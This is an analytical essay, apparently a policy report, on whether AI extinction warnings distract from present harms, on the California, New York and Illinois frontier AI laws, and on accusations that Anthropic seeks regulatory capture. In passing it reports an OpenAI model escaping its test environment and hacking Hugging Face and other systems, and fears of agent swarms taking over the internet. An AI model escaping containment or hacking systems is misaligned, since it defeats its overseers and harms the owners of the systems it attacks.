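A fall of 0.42 is well outside this range, but a fall of a tenth of a point is not. The second and third studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in the second were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, while people in the third rated all of them. I trust the third study more because it was also larger, but together the two studies don't rule out a small effect.

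People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both work, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Defenders have been less careful, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

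Participants in the experiments rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could give 9 out of 10 to both. This limitation matters more than the odd result in the second study, because the distraction claim is about what happens when there isn't enough time or money for both. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two would be a closer test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings in the first two studies, but their conclusion rests on the ratings. People do think about such trade-offs when asked about priorities. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at Americans who rejected the statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36 per cent of them gave, was that other priorities were more important, climate change in particular.

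Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, and months of news coverage might affect them differently.

The third study was partly a replication by the same two researchers, and nobody else seems to have published one. The finding that warnings change how people see AI has more support. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions before and after reading about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little difference, but a text warning of its dangers changed their perceptions substantially.

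### Warnings from people with something to gain

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but did not test how readers respond when the person giving the warning runs an AI company. The closest thing to a test comes from political consultants. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious first told them to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Listeners found this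 far more persuasive, and many were horrified.

This was not a controlled experiment. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, gives no sample size and was looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Still, it suggests that an executive's statement persuades people less than an incident does. The first round also bears directly on distraction, because participants supported six proposed policies, including a larger say for citizens over data centres, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

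People can share the executives' fear without trusting them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and only 24 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who trusted the leaders was also concerned, 49 per cent were concerned and did not trust them. Some may have got the idea elsewhere. Others may believe a company they distrust when it says something bad about its own product, as they might believe a car dealer who says the brakes are faulty.

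The poll also gives little evidence that the autumn's warnings had displaced other worries. When asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A week later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that voters of both parties were worried about jobs. Polls like these can't show how worried people would have been without the warnings.

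Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reported that many computer science professors at leading American universities thought big AI companies supported regulation to lock out challengers. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), investigators who look in public sources for signs of AI escaping control say they treat the companies as interested parties. One warned that stories of systems "going rogue" may be meant for investors. Investors seem untroubled by the idea of an existential threat. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported that the idea, if anything, helped the companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

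A better experiment would be cheap to run. It would show all participants the same warning, attributed at random to a chief executive, a professor or an employee who had resigned, and then ask them to divide a fixed number of committee hearings between future and present harms.

### Lawmakers' time, new laws and research money

Experiments on newspaper readers cannot show what a legislature would otherwise have done with its time. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

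The institutions may matter more here because the public is not very interested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and his coauthors work for campaigning and policy organisations that take extinction seriously, so they were probably hoping for a different result. Their findings suggest that extinction warnings have not captured the public's attention. But they also cite research showing that elites and institutions largely decide what happens on issues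 voters don't care much about, and critics such as Kayser-Bril think the companies have distracted those elites and institutions.

Counting hearings or laws would help, but the result can depend on whether one counts the number or the share devoted to present harms. Suppose a committee used to hold two hearings a year on AI, both about present harms, and now holds six, three about present harms and three about extinction. A critic will call this distraction because the share about present harms has fallen from all to half, while a defender will disagree because the number has risen from two to three. Neither can be sure without knowing how many hearings there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. If the warnings got the committee interested in AI, they added one hearing on present harms, but if ChatGPT would have led to six hearings anyway, all on present harms, the warnings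 displaced three. Leach's study of the Senate hearings traced which ideas senators repeated, not how they divided their time.

Politicians appear to have kept addressing AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs alongside the most powerful models. The EU's final AI Act kept its rules on high-risk uses and deepfakes. When the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, it cited red tape and competitiveness. In May 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and it had passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that found fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though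 it could not rule out a catastrophe.

The best example for those who think extinction warnings distract from present harms is the British summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with AI's effects on society. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do address those harms.

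Research money is harder to trace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This could support the claim that attention shifted within elite institutions. But most of these donors gave because they were worried about extinction, and might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Groups concerned with present harms did not obviously lose their own donors. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more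 than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

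## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. Readers can now test the use claim by comparing what companies said with the text of the laws they supported or fought. All three laws descend from a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to soften that bill and later endorsed its successor. A White House adviser then accused the company of regulatory capture.

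### From SB 1047 to SB 315

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Its official sponsors were nonprofit groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The bill would not have required them to get a licence like the one Altman had proposed in 2023.

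Most of the industry opposed the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

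Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much lighter, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The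 Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025 in a form close to SB 1047. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it stupid. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace nearly all of it with the wording of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back a few provisions, and she signed the final amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the provisions they lost, including the yearly audit, the ban on unsafe releases and the whistleblower section.

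Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Only five legislators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Three trade groups opposed it because certified auditors and settled safety standards did not yet exist, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Google and Meta belong to two of these groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for catastrophes.

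Every version uses the same computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The versions differ in their duties and in the second test a company must meet before the main duties apply to it.

| Bill or law | Second test | Yearly audit | Ban on unsafe release | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | $100m training cost | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
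| SB 53 | $500m revenue | No | No | 15 days | $1m |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | $100m training cost | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $500m revenue | No | No | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |
| SB 315 | $500m revenue | From 2028 | No | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |

### Election money for and against the laws

Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its biggest fight was against Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026, and it spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Committees that favour safety rules spent $19 million on his side, according to *Anthropic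 and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation.

Much of the money for Bores came through Public First, a network that Anthropic supports. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's donation can still help candidates indirectly, because it can pay for policy work and leave more of other donors' money for elections.

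Brad Carson, who runs Public First, denied that it was an Anthropic tool. He told Fortune (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of that total had come from Anthropic by the end of June. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, which would have raised its share from a quarter to two fifths if nobody else had given in the meantime.

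Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and treats it all as one industry's attempt to buy favourable policy. But the donors funded opposing sides on state safety laws. Adam Kovacevich, who heads one of the trade groups that opposed SB 315, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for such laws. If the laws protected the leading AI companies as a group, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to help fund the campaign against them. They might still protect Anthropic in particular, as David Sacks alleged.

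### Sacks's accusation and the replies

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was replying to a new essay by Clark, who described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some members of Congress also suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors.

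Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protected start-ups could help everyone, much as food labels do. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect start-ups, and had proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

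Neither man replied that the arguments about AI risk had an independent origin. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get a particular kind of law, and they answered by describing the law. Amodei's point about customers is reasonable, but it applies only to start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, not to those that hope to build competing ones.

Sacks's claim about who caused the state laws is doubtful. Nonprofit groups and a state senator began SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it late and with reservations. Bores and Gounardes wrote a stricter bill than the one Anthropic had endorsed in California. Anthropic did help keep such laws possible by opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Amodei called the ban "too blunt". But the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, so many others opposed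 it too.

### Would a start-up be covered?

A rough estimate shows how much a company must spend on computing to reach the threshold. Suppose a chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then $10^{26}$ operations take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

or about $140 million. The start-up with a 7-billion-parameter model, from the earlier comparison with Europe's threshold, uses less than a thousandth of that computing and has no duties under SB 53. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would have fallen below the line.

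A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and little revenue could cross the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. SB 53 would then require it to publish a short notice with each new model, with details such as the release date and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who reported a danger. It would not have to publish a safety plan. The clause on civil fines names only large developers, so the $1 million penalty would not apply to the start-up.

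Amodei therefore overstated the exemption slightly when he wrote that it covers any company with revenue below $500 million. But he was right that larger companies bear most of the cost. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the regulator's expenses, and each company in Illinois pays a proportionate share, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

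Bores and Gounardes had wanted the test to use computing costs instead of revenue, partly because a developer can raise billions from investors while selling almost nothing. The revenue test that Anthropic had promoted prevailed, and it spares the well-funded newcomers that might challenge Anthropic, which is the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts.

The capture theory could still hold among companies above the threshold, where a rule can raise rivals' costs. Anthropic observed in its 2024 letter that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans and that some companies had none. A law that makes every large developer publish a plan costs least for those that have already written one, and any fixed cost weighs more on a company just over the threshold than on a much larger one. But writing such a plan is a small expense for companies of this size.

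The text is less clear about a start-up that adapts another company's model. The original training run counts towards the computing threshold, so a firm that adjusted a very large open model might seem to have trained a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the firm's own computing counts. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them, and a small firm might have to pay a lawyer to do this.

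### Lower thresholds, customers and a federal law

Critics can reply that today's exemptions may not last. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A state department must also review the law's definitions every year, but it is instructed to keep them aimed at "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. It could therefore recommend raising the computing threshold as easily as lowering it, and any change would still require legislators to act.

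If the threshold stays the same, it will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the training run that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in four years. The revenue test would still exempt most of the newly covered companies from the heavier duties.

Airia, which sells compliance tools, predicts that the duties in SB 315 will also reach other businesses through contracts. This is plausible, since a developer that has 72 hours to report an incident will want its customers to tell it about problems quickly. Such clauses would burden start-ups that build products on Claude or ChatGPT. They would not obviously help Anthropic against its competitors, because a customer who disliked the paperwork could switch to a smaller developer with fewer duties.

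The possibility of a federal law raises a more serious objection. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as a de facto national standard. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Both OpenAI and Anthropic would prefer a federal standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, the companies would have a light rule nationwide and protection from stricter state laws.

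Illinois tried to guard against part of this. Its agency can accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's only if the federal rules also include independent audits, but Congress could override that condition. A national law of this kind would do little to shut out start-ups. Critics would instead accuse the companies of co-optation, for helping to settle on a weak standard while a stronger one was still possible.

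### How allies weaken a cause

The classic study of co-optation is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. Selznick used the word to describe how an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to itself. The agency gave local farm organisations a large part in its agricultural work. They defended it politically, but they also shifted its policies in favour of the better-off farmers they represented. Co-optation may therefore change the organisation as well as the outsiders it absorbs.

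Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen divided the process into stages in a 2005 article on community mediation. In this movement, American volunteers helped neighbours settle disputes outside the courts. The authorities first accept that the movement has a point and begin to deal with it. They adopt its language and methods, then draw in its leaders and members, whose goals shift towards the authorities' own. Eventually they write rules that make the altered version official. Many founders had wanted communities to depend less on courts, but courts came to use mediation to clear their backlogs.

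Daniel Jaffee found something similar in a case where the powerful partner was a business. Activists and small roasters had built fair trade coffee to get peasant farmers a better price. In 2000 Starbucks, facing protests, agreed to sell some of it, and the American certifier let large companies use the label while buying only a small part of their coffee on fair trade terms. In 2011 the certifier left the international fair trade system and decided to admit coffee from plantations, which the label had excluded. Jaffee argued in a 2012 article, "Weak Coffee", that companies had co-opted the movement mainly by diluting its standards. The weaker standards hurt farmers, but the large buyers also greatly increased sales of certified coffee.

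### Did Anthropic weaken the bills or help them pass?

On 7 August 2024, four professors with no AI company to protect called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Eight days later, a state Assembly committee dropped a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill and sharply narrowed the state's power to act before a model had done any harm. Anthropic had asked for both changes, and it told Newsom in a letter that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version.

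By the professors' standard, a corporate ally had helped push the bill below the minimum, which fits the definition of co-optation, at least as far as the text is concerned. Wiener, however, called the amendments reasonable and said they addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. He also kept several provisions Anthropic disliked, including identity checks on large cloud computing customers, a short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that the company thought people could abuse.

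Newsom vetoed the softened bill, so the concessions did not produce a law. He would hardly have signed the stricter version, so Anthropic's amendments probably did not prevent a law either. Its half-hearted endorsement may have contributed to the veto, because a letter from the one large developer in favour, saying it was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs, was of limited use to a governor under pressure from the other developers.

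The veto did more to make SB 53 light than anything Anthropic did, because Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Still, Anthropic endorsed a law weaker than the one it had recommended a year earlier. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic said that transparency alone might let companies adopt "very weak safety and security practices" and suffer nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as greater liability for catastrophes. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own plan faces a fine of at most $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every 75 minutes in October 2025. The law has no liability clause and requires no audit.

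Brookings describes SB 53 as a first step that lets the state collect evidence now to regulate better later. Events in New York partly contradict this, because Hochul used SB 53 as a reason not to go further. She offered its text as a replacement for a stricter bill that the legislature had already passed. Gounardes complained that "tech and venture capital" were trying to write their own safety laws. This is the nearest parallel to fair trade coffee, since a weakened standard in one place made it easier to weaken the standard in another. Anthropic's role is unclear. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry in general.

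Bores nevertheless counted the result as progress. He said New York had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety, as some in industry were trying to claim". His view gained further support in Illinois, where Anthropic and OpenAI supported the audit that trade groups opposed. A company that had joined the cause to keep the rules light should have opposed it too.

The auditor, however, checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a safety group that helped shape the bill, called it "a huge step forward", but pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan, pass its audit and release a model that was "still a risky thing to have out in the world". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says several companies' plans are too vague to audit, and wants other states to set standards for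 what the plans must contain.

Anthropic has since asked for more than any of the three laws requires. When it announced its second donation to Public First Action in July 2026, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In 2024 it had objected to most enforcement before any harm occurred, but had predicted that stricter rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Its position changed roughly within that period, which favours the view that it thought the earlier rules premature and was not trying to keep them weak permanently.

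But a blog post commits Anthropic to very little. It would be better evidence if the company supported a bill that included a power to block releases, and kept supporting it through committee without asking for that power to be removed. Because so much of Public First's money now comes from Anthropic, it would also help to know what Public First does when safety groups want a provision that the company opposes.

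## The AI companies' calls for limits in late 2026

In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked governments to limit what their own companies could build. Amodei went furthest, proposing that an official agency should be able to stop Anthropic from training a new model. Sacks, by then co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, again called this regulatory capture.

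*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier dispute between Amodei and Sacks, in August. The investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then wrote that an agency for approving models would create long queues, like those at the offices where Americans get their driving licences. By the end of November, enough details of Amodei's plan were available to examine it.

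### From Coxon's resignation to 30 November

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause in AI development. Shortly afterwards, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

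*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours, and that Musk and Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, backed the general direction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. On 23 September, at the United Nations Security Council, Altman urged countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. ABC News reported that Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Yet on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which they promised to police themselves.

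Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Ten days later, the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of one another.

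### What each company asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter article, describes them in some detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
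3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as bank examiners do.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that reached them without matching improvements in safety and security.

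Parekh observes that the second and fifth parts together come close to "a license to train". Altman asked the Senate for something similar in 2023 but argued against it in 2025.

Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed "in most areas", and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly caused, even if they had obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. A company seeking protection would benefit from a weak national law that overrode the states. Amodei asked for nearly the reverse, although "most areas" leaves some room for negotiation.

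OpenAI was much less specific. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the principles that there should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability (quoted in Downes, 2026).

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word or fragment that actually comes next in a text of $N$ fragments, its perplexity is

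$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. The score depends on the text used to test the model, so whoever enforced a limit would have to choose that text, and companies would have reason to argue about the choice.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the proposal amounted to "no limits". That is a little harsh, since the second principle would be a real constraint if somebody set the thresholds and enforced them. But OpenAI did not ask for any particular official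 to have that power.

Hassabis asked for even less. He endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an international agreement that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments to "get this balance right". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists Burnham's four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts check their work, and that the public can trust AI to do good. A company could endorse all four without knowing what it would have to give up.

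### The fixed-cost argument

Sacks replied to Amodei the same day. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Suppose that complying with the rules costs every company \$20 million a year. The burden on a company is $F/R$, where $F$ is that cost and $R$ is the company's yearly revenue. The third column shows how the burden changes if the law exempts companies with revenue below \$500 million, as the state laws do for their main duties.

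| Yearly revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| \$50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| \$500 million | 4% | 4% |
| \$10 million | 200% | 0 |

Without an exemption, Sacks is right. European privacy law provides some evidence for this pattern. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), Mingdong He reports that compliance costs fall steadily as firms get larger, presumably relative to their size.

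With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing, and the disadvantage moves to the company that has just reached the threshold, whose burden is 100 times that of the largest company. A firm with revenue of \$490 million would also have a reason to stay below the threshold, because another \$10 million in sales would bring \$20 million in costs. Raising the threshold to \$5 billion would cut the highest possible burden to 0.4 per cent of revenue, but it would exempt more companies that might have dangerous models.

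According to Parekh, Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei said in August that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. OpenAI's proposed limits would also affect only models approaching a capability threshold. Both plans would therefore exclude the small custom models Sacks is concerned about, unless lawmakers removed the exemptions.

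They might, because the exemptions are in some tension with the argument for safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. An exemption based on capability would also not cover a newcomer with little revenue and a very powerful model. Compliance costs of \$20 million would be 200 per cent of this company's revenue, but if investors had given it \$2 billion, they would be 1 per cent of its money and not much of a barrier.

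### What a waiting period would do to competition

Audits and embedded evaluators have a large fixed cost, but a waiting period mainly costs a company time. Suppose a new model would speed up research by a fraction $g$ compared with its predecessor. During a wait of $w$ days the company carries on with the older model, so it loses

$$w \times \frac{g}{1+g}$$

days of progress at the faster pace. If $g$ is 25 per cent, a 60-day wait costs 12 days and a 90-day wait costs 18. A small company whose models are well behind the frontier would lose nothing.

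Which of the large companies would benefit depends on how Congress defined "significantly greater capabilities", the condition that would trigger the wait. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, all the leading companies would wait in turn and the leader would keep most of its lead. If it means greater than those of anyone else's model, only the leader would wait, and the others could catch up.

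Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was by then winning the race. He thinks Amodei believes his own warnings, but says Anthropic wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted, and would revise its proposals if they got in its way. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Defenders can read this as keeping careful companies from losing ground to competitors, while critics can read it as protecting the leading company.

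The timing is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern about risk. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023. OpenAI was ahead then, and Anthropic was ahead when he began to recommend slowing down. But the technology had also changed. He argued that slowing down to study the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026 about how AI goes wrong.

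If the plan only protected Anthropic's lead, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had little reason to welcome it. The companies might still gain from it together, as the members of a cartel do. Cartel members all profit if everyone holds back, but each is tempted to cheat, so they need someone to enforce the agreement. The firms Stigler described got the state to do this. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

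Companies that honestly feared a dangerous race would have the same problem as a cartel and ask for the same help. One could tell the two apart by what the law restrained. A cartel wants to keep prices up and newcomers out, and limits on training the most powerful models do neither directly. The companies could still undercut each other on the models already for sale. An agency with the power to block training could keep newcomers out if it used that power only against them, which is a reason to want the "defined administrative process" that, according to Parekh, Amodei asked for.

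Amodei's call for tighter controls on exports to China has attracted less of this criticism, although it is the proposal that most obviously burdens rivals. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese companies compete with Anthropic, so the controls would help it commercially, whatever their value for security. They would also reduce Nvidia's sales, which gives Huang an interest in opposing them.

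### Elections, share sales and the advertising value of danger

The Associated Press offered two explanations for the September warnings: the companies wanted to achieve political goals before the midterm elections, and they and their investors stood to make money from share sales on a nervous stock market. It also reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

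The elections were on 3 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. If Anthropic had issued its warnings only to influence voters and sell shares, it could have dropped the subject afterwards. Instead, on 30 November Amodei asked for more than he had in September, including a power to block training. This counts against the Associated Press's explanation, at least for Anthropic, but doesn't rule it out, because a listed company still cares about its share price and the political opportunity had grown. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reports that senators were preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new year.

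Serazio makes the more general claim that warnings advertise a product's power. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but it still alarmed cryptographers, and any investor would have concluded from it that the company's unreleased models were powerful.

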